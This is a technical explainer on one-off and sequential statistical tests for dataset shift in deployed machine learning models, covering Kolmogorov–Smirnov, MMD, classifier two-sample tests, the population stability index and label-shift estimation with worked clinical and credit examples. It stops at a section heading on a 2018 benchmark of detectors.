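# One-off and sequential tests for dataset shift: what each detects and where each falls short

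## What dataset shift is and what a test for it has to decide

Dataset shift is a difference in distribution between the data used to develop a machine learning model and the data the model receives in use. Developers fit a model to past examples and estimate its accuracy on other past examples, so both the predictions and the accuracy estimate depend on new cases resembling old ones. When they don't, the model usually keeps producing predictions with no outward sign of a problem. Statistical tests for dataset shift are designed to provide that sign. Such monitoring is far from routine, even in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li et al., 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

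### The kinds of shift

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives an example that illustrates the basic ideas. In August a clinic trains a model to predict pneumonia from chest X-rays. In the training data, from the previous year, 0.1% of patients have the disease, and for several months the model flags about 0.1% of new patients. In January it flags 5%. The model is the same, so the X-rays must have changed.

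Let X stand for the input (the X-ray) and Y for the label (pneumonia or not). The source distribution is the joint distribution of X and Y in the data the clinic used to build and check the model. The target distribution is their joint distribution among the patients the model is now used on. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) use the term dataset shift for any difference between the two. Most of the literature is about narrower kinds of shift, which differ in what stays fixed.

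Under label shift, the class proportions P(Y) change while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. A winter outbreak causes label shift if pneumonia becomes more common but looks the same on an X-ray. The probability of pneumonia given a particular X-ray then changes too. Suppose that a certain shadow is 100 times as common among patients with pneumonia as among those without it. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the shadow has a 9% chance of pneumonia when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and an 84% chance when 5% do.

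Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the distribution of labels given the input, P(Y|X), stays the same. The clinic might start admitting many nursing home residents, whose X-rays differ from those of its earlier patients, but a patient with a given X-ray would still have the same chance of disease.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same input now calls for a different prediction. New diagnostic guidelines would cause it if they led physicians to diagnose pneumonia where they had previously diagnosed something else. Label shift generally changes P(Y|X) too, as the shadow example shows, so the categories overlap unless a definition adds further conditions. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, for example, require P(X) to stay constant when the inputs determine the label, as in fraud detection. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) allows that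 some concept shifts also change P(X).

The older literature uses these terms inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that some authors used "concept shift" for the whole field, and that one definition of covariate shift required P(Y|X) to change while others required it to stay constant. They also restricted covariate shift to problems in which the inputs cause the label, and label shift (their "prior probability shift") to problems in which the label causes the inputs, such as diagnosis. Dolin and colleagues define the same shifts without that restriction.

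Detecting a shift does not identify its kind. In January the clinic has plenty of X-rays but few confirmed diagnoses, and the jump from 0.1% to 5% could come from an outbreak or from a change in who visits the clinic. Under the assumptions in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. The clinic's estimate of prevalence should depend on which one occurred. Under covariate shift, the model's 5% may be about right, but under label shift, the model is still applying August's low base rate to doubtful X-rays, and Lipton and colleagues would suspect a true prevalence above 5%.

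A real change can also be of neither kind. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that an epidemic can raise the prevalence of a disease while mutations and partly effective vaccines alter its symptoms, which breaks both assumptions. In their view, an alarm should depend on whether the shift harms the model's performance.

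### Risk, harm and tolerance

Making that distinction requires a measure of performance. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each prediction, for example 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The risk of a model f is its expected loss, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the error rate under this 0–1 loss. Risk depends on both the model and the distribution. A rule that never diagnosed pneumonia would have a risk of 0.1% on the August data and 5% in a January when one patient in twenty had the disease. The choice of loss also matters, since few clinics would accept such a rule even in August. With a larger penalty for a missed case than for a needless follow-up, the rule's risk would better reflect the harm of missing cases.

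Write R_S and R_T for the risk on the source and on the target distribution. Podkopaev and Ramdas count a shift as harmful when

R_T(f) > R_S(f) + ε_tol,

where ε_tol is a tolerance that the user sets in advance. Every other shift is benign, including one that lowers the risk.

They illustrate a benign label shift with two classes of points in the plane. Class 0 is centred at (−2, 0) and class 1 at (2, 0), each with a Gaussian spread of unit variance in both directions. Class 1 makes up 70% of the source and 30% of the target. The error rates follow from this set-up in a few steps. The best rule for the source predicts class 1 wherever the density of class 1, weighted by 0.7, exceeds that of class 0, weighted by 0.3. This reduces to 4x₁ > ln(0.3/0.7), or x₁ > −0.21, where x₁ is the horizontal coordinate. The rule misclassifies 1.35% of class 1 and 3.69% of class 0. Its risk is therefore

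- on the source, 0.7 × 1.35% + 0.3 × 3.69% ≈ 2.05%;
- on the target, 0.3 × 1.35% + 0.7 × 3.69% ≈ 2.99%.

Swapping the class proportions has raised the error rate by less than one percentage point. Refitting the rule to the target would move the cut-off to +0.21 and bring the error back to 2.05%, so retraining could only undo that small increase. Even if class 1 vanished, the error would reach only 3.69%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, which Podkopaev and Ramdas use in their simulations, no label shift would count as harmful here.

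The result depends on how well the classes separate. With the centres at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the same swap raises the error of the source-optimal rule from 13.9% to 22.1%, which exceeds the five-point tolerance. The result also depends on how the user states the tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a relative tolerance, under which a shift is harmful when R_T exceeds (1 + ε_tol) R_S. A rise from 2.05% to 2.99% is a relative increase of 46%, so their benign example would count as harmful under a relative tolerance of 10%.

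In their example of benign covariate shift, the inputs are spread evenly over a unit square in the source and concentrated towards the origin in the target. In both, the label depends, up to a little noise, on whether a point lies outside the same fixed circle, so a model that has learned the circle well still works.

In practice, there is often evidence of a shift but none about risk. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a widely used model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, around the arrival of COVID-19. Between three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first case, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The daily number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts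 after nurses complained that there were too many. Cancelled elective surgery had left sicker patients on the wards, which could explain the higher share. The change is clear, but whether the error rate rose is unknown because Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy. They add that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital that is short of staff, a harm that an error rate does not measure.

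### The vocabulary of testing

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which is assumed true until the data make it implausible. Suppose the clinic takes a batch of 1,000 new X-rays and counts how many the model flags. The null hypothesis is that the flag rate is still 0.1%, or one patient in the batch on average. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. If the model flags three patients, the p-value is 8%, because three or more flags would occur that often by chance; with five flags it falls to 0.4%.

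If the clinic raises an alarm whenever the p-value is 5% or less, it will raise one at four or more flags. An alarm when the null hypothesis is true is a false alarm, and its probability is the type I error, here 1.9%. Power is the probability of an alarm when the null hypothesis is false, and it depends on how far the flag rate has moved. This test's power is only 14% if the rate has doubled to 0.2%, about 74% if it has risen to 0.5%, and almost 100% at the 5% of the January example. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence of stability unless the batch was large enough for the test to detect the changes that matter.

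All these figures are for a one-off test, which the clinic runs once on a sample whose size it fixed beforehand. If the clinic instead tests a fresh batch every week, it runs 52 tests a year. The probability of at least one false alarm in the year is then about 63%, even though the probability for each test is still 1.9%.

A sequential test is designed for repeated looks at the data. The user updates it as data arrive and may stop at any time. The usual guarantee is that, under the null hypothesis, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen level δ. This guarantee is called anytime-valid because it holds at all times simultaneously, however often the user inspects the data. One family of sequential tests obtains it by treating the evidence as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. Another measure of false alarms is the average run length, the expected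 number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed.

In continuous monitoring, it matters how soon an alarm comes as well as whether it comes. The detection delay is the number of observations between the change and the alarm. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, call the control of false alarms "validity" and the speed of detection "efficiency", and remark that their methods guarantee validity automatically, whereas efficiency "is often an art". A one-off test also has a delay, although its definition doesn't mention one. If the test is run once a year, in December, a change in the first week of January goes unnoticed until then.

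### Two questions that sort the tests

Whether a test looks once or continuously is one of the two questions that sort the field. The other concerns the null hypothesis, which can be either of two statements:

- nothing has changed: P_T(X, Y) = P_S(X, Y);
- the risk has not risen by more than the tolerance: R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + ε_tol.

If nothing has changed, the risk has not risen, so the second null hypothesis is true whenever the first is. The reverse does not hold. In the Gaussian example, the share of points that the model assigns to class 1 falls from 70% to 32%, which a test for any change could detect from a few dozen cases. That alarm would be correct because the first null hypothesis is false. But the second is true with a five-point tolerance, so a test of it that raised an alarm on the same data would be wrong. Two tests with the same nominal type I error can therefore differ in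 which alarms count as errors.

A test for "any change" can detect changes only in the quantities it observes. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) tests whether the distribution of the inputs has changed. Such a test cannot detect a concept shift that leaves P(X) unchanged, however large the sample. A test for a rise in risk needs true labels from the target, because the risk depends on Y. In the clinic these labels are confirmed diagnoses, which come late and cost money.

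The two questions give four combinations:

| | Null hypothesis: nothing has changed | Null hypothesis: risk has not risen beyond the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| One-off | Maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel two-sample test (Rabanser and colleagues) | Performance deviation test (Dolin and colleagues) |
| Sequential | Conformal test martingale (Vovk and colleagues) | Sequential test for a risk increase (Podkopaev and Ramdas) |

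Some tests fit their cell because of their purpose more than their exact null hypothesis. Detectron, the method of *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), belongs with the one-off tests for harm. So does a test by Kamulete which, as Podkopaev and Ramdas describe it, judges harm by outlier scores instead of a measured loss.

Rabanser and colleagues argue for testing once for any change. They want a warning from as few examples as possible, without waiting for labels. They also concede that distributions shift constantly, that many shifts are benign, and that nobody can compute the target error directly without labels. Dolin and colleagues also favour comparing two fixed samples, but they use both null hypotheses in order, first testing for a change in the data and then, if they find one, testing performance. This saves labels, but a harmful change that the first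 test misses never reaches the second.

Vovk and colleagues test continuously for any departure from the assumption that the data are independent draws from one distribution, and they propose retraining when the evidence against it is strong. But when their test uses the model's prediction errors and the model still predicts well under a moderate covariate shift, the test raises no alarm, which they consider correct because the model does not need retraining. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) continues this line of research.

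Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that monitoring should be continuous and that only harmful shifts should trigger an alarm, since needless alarms cause delays and make deployment more expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, keep this formulation and try to reduce the number of labels it needs by combining a small labelled sample with a model's predictions on unlabelled data. Dolin and colleagues also point out that any monitor of average risk can miss a model getting worse for one group of patients, because the average can stay steady. For example, a model could pass such a test every week while improving for young patients and getting worse for old ones.

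## One-off tests for a change in the inputs

A credit scorecard is a model that predicts each customer's probability of default, which usually means missing three payments within twelve months. If a bank's scorecard predicts that 5 of 100 new customers will default, the bank can count the actual defaults only a year later, but it knows the customers' incomes and debts on the day they apply. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that banks therefore compare these inputs with those in the data used to develop the scorecard and treat a substantial difference as an early warning.

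A test on the inputs needs no labels, so a clinic can run it as soon as a batch of X-rays arrives. The test assumes that the observations are independent draws, but the user does not have to specify how the inputs are distributed or which kind of shift to expect. The null hypothesis, P_S(X) = P_T(X), does not involve the model, so the same test can be used for every model that uses the same data.

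### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distribution of a single numerical feature, such as age, in two samples. Let F_S(z) be the share of source patients aged z or younger, and F_T(z) the same share among target patients. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two over all ages:

D = max_z |F_S(z) − F_T(z)|.

If 40% of source patients and 52% of target patients are 60 or younger, and the gap is smaller at every other age, then D = 0.12. For a continuous feature, the distribution of D under the null hypothesis depends only on the sample sizes, so the same threshold works for age, blood pressure or income. With 1,000 patients in each sample, a test at the 5% level raises an alarm when D exceeds about 0.061.

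Most models use many features, and testing each one separately multiplies false alarms just as weekly testing does. Rabanser and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction. With K features, they raise an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, where α is the level for the whole set of tests. This keeps the overall type I error at or below α no matter how the features depend on each other, but it reduces power. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, K is 784, and the threshold for D rises from 0.061 to about 0.102.

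Testing features one at a time cannot detect a change in how they relate to each other. Suppose two features each follow a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.8 in the source and −0.8 in the target. Each feature's distribution is unchanged, so more data will not help. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) observed this failure in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, using artificial data streams. They treated the label as one more column and changed only its relation to the inputs. In two of the five families of streams, the feature-by-feature test missed every change, while tests that compared all columns jointly detected all of them.

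The test also needs values with a natural order. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example of values without one, the channel through which a customer applies for credit, such as a branch, a website or a telephone call. A chi-squared test on the counts suits such categories better.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features at once. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, start from the fact that two distributions are equal if every bounded continuous function has the same average under both. Checking every such function is impossible with finite data, so they search a smaller class F for the function whose averages differ most:

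MMD(F, P_S, P_T) = sup over f in F of (E[f(x)] − E[f(y)]),

where x comes from the source and y from the target. Their class consists of smooth functions built from a kernel k, which measures the similarity of two points. Formally, it is the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. For this class, the search has an exact solution:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x′ is a second independent draw from the source and y′ one from the target. The first two terms are the average similarities within each distribution, and the last contains the average similarity between them. If the distributions are equal, the terms cancel. To estimate MMD², the user replaces each expectation with an average over pairs of observations, leaving out the pairs that match a point with itself.

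The user still needs a threshold, and a permutation test is a common way to get one:

1. Compute MMD² for the source and target samples.
2. Pool the two samples, shuffle them and split them again into groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute MMD² for the shuffled groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and raise an alarm if the original value is among the largest 5%.

Under the null hypothesis, the pooled data are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely, so the original split should not stand out among the shuffled ones. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) emphasises that this permutation test controls the type I error at any sample size, which thresholds from large-sample approximations do not guarantee. The argument fails if some patients contribute several X-rays to one sample, because shuffling then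 breaks up groups of similar images.

The kernel determines which differences the test detects. With a Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), MMD is zero only if the distributions are equal. With a polynomial kernel of degree two, it is also zero for any two distributions with the same mean and variance, even if one has much heavier tails.

The width σ of a Gaussian kernel also affects what the test detects. If σ is far larger than the squared distances in the data, k is approximately 1 − ‖x − x′‖²/σ. Substituting this into the formula gives MMD² ≈ 2‖μ_S − μ_T‖²/σ, where μ_S and μ_T are the mean inputs, so the test detects little except a change in the mean. If σ is tiny, k is close to zero for any two distinct points, and so are all three averages. Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample, a common default. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test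 for Functional Data* (2020) cites methods that instead choose the kernel to increase power.

Rabanser and colleagues warn that kernel tests lose much of their power as the number of features grows. Gretton and colleagues, however, report good results on high-dimensional gene-expression data and describe an artificial Gaussian example in which performance improved with dimension. Both findings can hold because an added feature provides more evidence if it has also shifted, but if it is only noise, it makes all pairs of points less similar and hides the difference.

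Computing MMD exactly requires comparing every pair of points, so doubling the data quadruples the work. Much recent research tries to reduce this computation. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) uses the Nyström method, which approximates the kernel through a small set of landmark points. Pullu and colleagues use random Fourier features, which convert each row of data into a list of random cosine values so that comparing two samples only requires comparing their averages. On a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol, their version took about 2.7 seconds per comparison with batches of about 2.75 million rows, while the exact test took 36 seconds with only 3,000 rows from each side.

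Pullu and colleagues tested the fast version in two drift settings. In the stronger one, it raised an alarm in 80.4% of the batches with drift and 3.2% of those without. They set the threshold from batches before the drift instead of by permutation. They left the inputs unchanged and altered an artificial label column that the test also used, so these figures don't show how well it would detect a change in the inputs alone. The test did not reliably detect drift that changed fewer than 0.6% of the labels.

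The feature-by-feature Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm in every batch, with or without drift. Pullu and colleagues attribute this to the combination of ID-like columns and the way they sampled the table. The values in such columns can differ almost completely between two extracts of the same table, so the test detected a real difference unrelated to the drift.

### Classifier two-sample tests

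A classifier can also serve as a two-sample test. If it can learn to distinguish source inputs from target inputs, the two distributions must differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure in five steps, which the clinic could carry out with 200 source and 200 target X-rays:

1. Mark each source X-ray 0 and each target X-ray 1. These marks record only where an X-ray came from, so the clinic needs no diagnoses.
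2. Shuffle the 400 X-rays and split them into two halves.
3. Train a classifier on one half to predict the marks.
4. Count its correct predictions on the other half.
5. Compare that count with what guessing would produce.

Suppose the classifier is right on 116 of the 200 held-out X-rays, an accuracy of 58%. Under the null hypothesis the marks are unpredictable, so the number of correct predictions follows a binomial distribution with 200 trials and a success probability of 1/2, which has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 7.1. The probability of 116 or more correct predictions is 1.4%, so a test at the 5% level raises an alarm, as it would for any count of 113 or more.

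The two samples should be the same size, because if 90% of the X-rays came from the source, a classifier could reach 90% accuracy by always predicting "source".

If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, Lopez-Paz and Oquab approximate the power at the 5% level as

Φ((ε√n − 0.82) / √(1/4 − ε²)),

where n is the number of held-out cases and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For an accuracy of 58% and 200 held-out cases, this gives 73%. The formula also shows a trade-off: more training data can raise ε, but leaves fewer cases for n. A weak classifier lowers the power without raising the type I error, because no classifier can do better than guessing when the distributions are equal.

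This approach works well when the difference involves patterns that a standard kernel would not emphasise. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared two categories of papers from a machine learning conference, using 149 held-out papers. A small neural network had a power of 100%, against 88% for the full MMD test. On images of positive and negative facial expressions, the two tests performed about equally well. The classifier's accuracy is also easier to interpret than an MMD value, and the clinic can see what has changed by inspecting the X-rays that the classifier most confidently assigned to the target.

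### Small subgroups and large samples

All these tests have difficulty detecting a change that affects only a small fraction of patients. If a fraction π of target patients come from a new distribution and the rest still follow the source, every difference in averages between source and target is π times what it would be if all patients had changed. D and MMD shrink by the same factor. Because random variation in both statistics shrinks with the square root of the sample size, detecting the change takes about 1/π² times as much data as detecting one that affects everyone. That is four times as much for a change affecting half the patients and a hundred times as much for one affecting a tenth.

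The image experiments of Pullu and colleagues fit this calculation well. When they added noise to every target image, the typical p-value of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test fell below 5% from 50 images onwards. With noise on half the images, it took 200 images, and with noise on a tenth, it took 10,000, the next sample size they tried after 1,000.

If the affected patients look unlike anyone in the source, the best possible classifier assigns them all to the target and everyone else to the source. With samples of equal size, it correctly classifies every source patient and the affected fraction π of target patients, so its accuracy is 50% + π/2. If 10% of target patients are affected, its accuracy is 55%, and by the power formula, the clinic needs about 620 held-out cases for 80% power. If 2% are affected, its accuracy is 51%, and the clinic needs about 15,500 cases.

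Gretton and colleagues prove that, at a fixed sample size, no test can guarantee high power against every possible difference between two distributions. In their example, they draw m² points from a distribution P and define Q as a random choice among those points. P and Q may be very different, but a sample of m points from Q usually contains no repeats, and it then looks exactly like a sample from P.

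With a large sample, a test can reject because of a very small shift. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, half the customers in a bank's development data were men, and in a new sample of 100,000 the share is 50.5%. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that treats the original share as exact gives a p-value of 0.15%. With the same shares but only 1,000 new customers, the p-value would be about 78%. Du Pisanie and colleagues believe that most practitioners would not consider the population unstable in either case. The rejection in the larger sample is still correct if the share really has changed. Customers in two different years rarely have exactly the same distribution, and a large enough sample will reveal any difference that the test can detect.

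A classifier test would have the same problem, but the classifier's accuracy would show how small the change was. No classifier could use sex to tell the old customers from the new ones with more than 50.25% accuracy.

### The population stability index

Banks commonly use a measure that puts the size of a change first. To compute the population stability index (PSI), an analyst divides a feature or a credit score into B bins. If q_j is the share of source customers in bin j and p_j the share of target customers,

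PSI = Σ_j (p_j − q_j) ln(p_j / q_j).

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the PSI and its usual thresholds to a 1994 book by Lewis. A value below 0.10 requires no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean that the bank should rebuild the model. For a feature with two equally common categories, the PSI reaches 0.10 when one category grows from 50% to about 66%, and 0.25 when it grows to about 74%. A rise to 50.5% gives a PSI of only 0.0001, so the trivial change in the share of men falls far below the threshold for investigation.

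A fixed threshold does not provide a fixed type I error, however. When nothing has changed, the PSI multiplied by the number of target customers n approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. Its average value is therefore about (B − 1)/n. With ten bins and 50 customers, that is 0.18 from chance alone. Potgieter and colleagues simulated this situation with equally large bins:

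| Target customers | PSI of 0.25 or more when nothing has changed | PSI of 0.25 or more when the true value is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

So the same rule gives a false alarm in almost a quarter of small portfolios and almost never in larger ones. For a type I error rate of 5%, the chi-squared approximation puts the threshold at about 0.34 with 50 customers and 0.034 with 500. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, likewise objects that analysts use the thresholds without considering either type of error. The index also becomes infinite when a bin is empty in one sample, unless the analyst drops that bin from the sum.

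Potgieter and colleagues also count the low alarm rate in the last column as a defect. This criticism is less convincing, because a large sample estimates the PSI accurately and a true value of 0.10 is well below 0.25. Whether the bank should act on such a change depends on lending considerations, not on type I error.

Their own proposal combines a tolerance with a stated error rate. The null hypothesis is that no bin's share has moved by more than δ, for example five percentage points, and the threshold depends on the sample size and the number of bins. The tolerance also limits the change in the loan portfolio's expected default rate to at most δ times the sum of the bins' default probabilities. If five bins have default probabilities of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 15%, a tolerance of five points allows a change of at most 1.5 points. This limit holds only if P(Y|X) has not changed, meaning that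 customers in each bin remain as likely to default as before. Data on the inputs alone cannot show whether this is true.

### Testing for a change in P(Y|X)

*A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Lei, 2020) tests this condition directly. Its null hypothesis is that P_S(Y|X) = P_T(Y|X) for all inputs, apart from a set with probability zero. The distribution of the inputs may differ under this hypothesis, so an alarm is evidence that P(Y|X) differs between source and target. A pure covariate shift should therefore trigger an input test but not this one, while a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged should do the reverse. Because the test compares how Y depends on X, it needs labels from both the source and the target.

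Hu and Lei first use part of the data to train classifiers that distinguish source from target, one using only X and one using X and Y together. From the predicted probabilities they estimate

V(x, y) = p_S(y|x) / p_T(y|x),

which is high when the label is more typical of the source than of the target for that input. They then take K target cases from the remaining data and rank each one's V within a separate batch of source cases. The rank, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is a conformal p-value, a measure of how well a new case conforms to earlier ones. If the inputs have shifted, Hu and Lei weight the cases by an estimate of p_T(x)/p_S(x) to correct for the difference.

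Under the null hypothesis, these p-values are uniform, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/12. If P(Y|X) has changed, target cases tend to rank lower. The test statistic is

T = √(12K) × (1/2 − Ū),

where Ū is the average p-value, and a test at the 5% level raises an alarm when T exceeds 1.645. With 100 target cases and an average of 0.44, T is 2.08.

The type I error is only approximately correct, even in large samples, and it depends on the estimated weights when the inputs have shifted. In Hu and Lei's simulations, logistic regression and neural networks generally gave good enough weights, though some versions needed larger samples. Random forests produced too many false alarms in every setting. A poor classifier can therefore cause false alarms in this test, whereas in Lopez-Paz and Oquab's test it only reduces power. *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (2024) develops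 a related test that also requires labels from both samples.

Neither result of Hu and Lei's test shows whether the model still works. P(Y|X) may be unchanged while the clinic sees more patients of a kind the model has always diagnosed badly. Conversely, swapping the class proportions in the Gaussian example changes P(Y|X) but raises the error rate by less than one percentage point. The clinic could use labels from the target to estimate the error rate directly. The test is more useful for deciding how to adapt the model, since methods that retrain it on reweighted source data assume that P(Y|X) has stayed the same.

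## One-off tests for a change in the labels, and how the detectors compare

Under label shift, a clinic can check whether pneumonia has become more common without waiting for confirmed diagnoses. Label shift means that the proportion of patients with pneumonia may change, but patients with pneumonia produce the same kinds of X-ray as before, and so do patients without it. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under this assumption and two further conditions, the class proportions have changed if and only if the distribution of the model's predictions has changed. The test they build on this result needs only the model's predictions, which the clinic already has for every patient.

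### From predictions to class proportions

Let ŷ = f(X) be the model's prediction. The argument has three steps:

1. The model is fixed, so the true class affects ŷ only through the input. If P(X|Y) is the same in the source and the target, P(ŷ|Y) is too. The model therefore makes each kind of error at the same rate as before.
2. The share of target cases with prediction i is the sum of the contributions from each class: P_T(ŷ = i) = Σ_j P_S(ŷ = i | Y = j) × P_T(Y = j).
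3. The clinic can estimate the left-hand side from unlabelled target data and the error rates from labelled source data that it did not use for training. With k classes, this leaves k equations for the k unknown class proportions.

In matrix form, μ = Cπ, where μ lists the share of predictions in each class, π lists the target class proportions, and C is the confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is P_S(ŷ = i | Y = j). Solving for π gives π = C⁻¹μ.

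With two classes, the calculation fits on one line. Let a be the share of class 1 for which the model predicts "1", b the share of class 0 for which it does so, and r the share of all target predictions that are "1". If π₁ is the proportion of class 1 in the target, then r = aπ₁ + b(1 − π₁), which gives

π₁ = (r − b) / (a − b).

Suppose a model predicts "1" for 90% of class 1 and 20% of class 0, and 62% of its predictions on the target data are "1". Class 1 then makes up (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 60% of the target data. Among 100 target patients, the model would predict "1" for 54 of the 60 in class 1 and 8 of the 40 in class 0, which adds up to 62.

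Counting the predictions would have given 62%, which is close only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If class 1 made up 5% of the target, the same model would predict "1" for 23.5% of patients. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* calls this method "Classify and Count" and notes that it tends to inherit the classifier's bias. Lipton and colleagues found an antecedent of the correction in a 1966 epidemiology paper on screening tests.

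The result depends on three conditions:

- P(X|Y) is the same in the source and the target.
- Every class in the target also occurs in the source.
- The confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, this means that a and b differ. A model that predicted "1" for half of each class would do so for half of all patients, whatever the class proportions.

A similar condition applies to any method that uses only the inputs. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) requires the input distributions of the classes to be linearly independent. If X-rays from a third class had the same distribution as an even mixture of those from the first two, these methods couldn't distinguish a target made up entirely of the third class from one split evenly between the first two.

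The model can be biased or poorly calibrated, but a better model gives a more precise estimate. With 1,000 target predictions and known error rates, the estimate of 60% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the model predicted "1" for 60% of class 1 and 50% of class 0, dividing by 0.10 instead of 0.70 would raise the standard error to about 16 points. A model may also never predict a rare class, in which case the matrix has no inverse. Lipton and colleagues suggest using predicted probabilities instead of predicted classes, or merging some classes.

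### The test

The test compares the model's predictions in the two samples, with the null hypothesis that the class proportions have not changed. If the source had equal numbers of each class, the model in the example would have predicted "1" for 55% of the source cases. With 1,000 cases in each sample, a gap of seven points or more would occur by chance about 0.15% of the time, so the test would raise an alarm. When the model outputs probabilities, the user can run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the probability for each class and apply the Bonferroni correction.

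Lipton and colleagues tried the test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, after removing some of the fives from the source. Its type I error stayed at the nominal level, and with half the fives removed it had more power than a kernel test on the images themselves. It did almost as well as a test that used the true labels, and its power grew as they trained the classifier longer. They attribute its advantage over the kernel test to the lower dimension of the predictions, which makes them far simpler to compare than whole images.

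### When the predictions move for another reason

Changes other than label shift can also alter the predictions. Suppose the clinic in the example buys a new scanner, and the share of class 0 that the model wrongly flags rises from 20% to 34%. Class 1 still makes up half of the patients. The model now predicts "1" for 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 34% = 62% of them, the same share as if class 1 had grown to 60% and the scanner had not changed. The alarm is correct because the inputs have changed, but the estimate of 60% for class 1 is ten points too high.

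Two changes can also cancel each other out. If class 1 grows from 50% to 60% while a milder form of the disease lowers the model's detection rate from 90% to about 78%, the share of "1" predictions stays at 55%. A test on the predicted classes would then have no power to detect the outbreak, even though the model was missing a larger share of cases.

Sometimes the estimate reveals the problem. If 95% of the predictions were "1", the formula would put class 1 at 107% of the target, which sampling error is unlikely to explain in a large sample. But many violations give plausible numbers, as in the scanner example. More elaborate estimators do not solve this. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* compared six methods for estimating class proportions under several kinds of shift, and none was robust to all of them.

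Covariate shifts also don't always change a model's predictions. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, compared tests on a model's outputs with MMD tests on features that a neural network extracted from the images. The output tests were best at detecting changes in prevalence. But when the mix of scanners changed in a set of 250 mammography exams, they detected only 25% of the shifts, while the feature tests detected at least 80% with every network except one with random weights. When the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients changed, the output tests detected fewer than 5% of the shifts.

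Can the clinic at least check whether label shift explains what it sees? Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the source to match the estimated class proportions and comparing its inputs with those of the target. Roschewitz and colleagues turn a similar comparison into a procedure for naming the shift:

1. Test both the outputs and the image features for a change.
2. If the test raises an alarm, estimate the target's class proportions on the assumption of label shift.
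3. Resample the source to give it those proportions, and compare the image features again.
4. If the features no longer differ, attribute the change to label shift. If they still differ, conclude that there is covariate shift, and that there is label shift as well if the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do.

They report that the procedure accurately distinguished the cases on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, using shifts they created by resampling. In the scanner example, the last step would fail if it used only predicted classes. The 60% estimate is calculated to reproduce the target's 62%, so the outputs would match after resampling and the procedure would report a label shift that had not occurred. Roschewitz and colleagues use predicted probabilities, whose full distribution may still differ, so their version is less prone to this error.

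A mismatch after reweighting is evidence against pure label shift, but label shift is not proven if the data match, because the same data can also fit covariate shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that the model's error rate would generally differ under the two kinds of shift. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows labels and features to shift together, but assumes that only a few features shift to keep the problem manageable.

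### A benchmark of detectors from 2018

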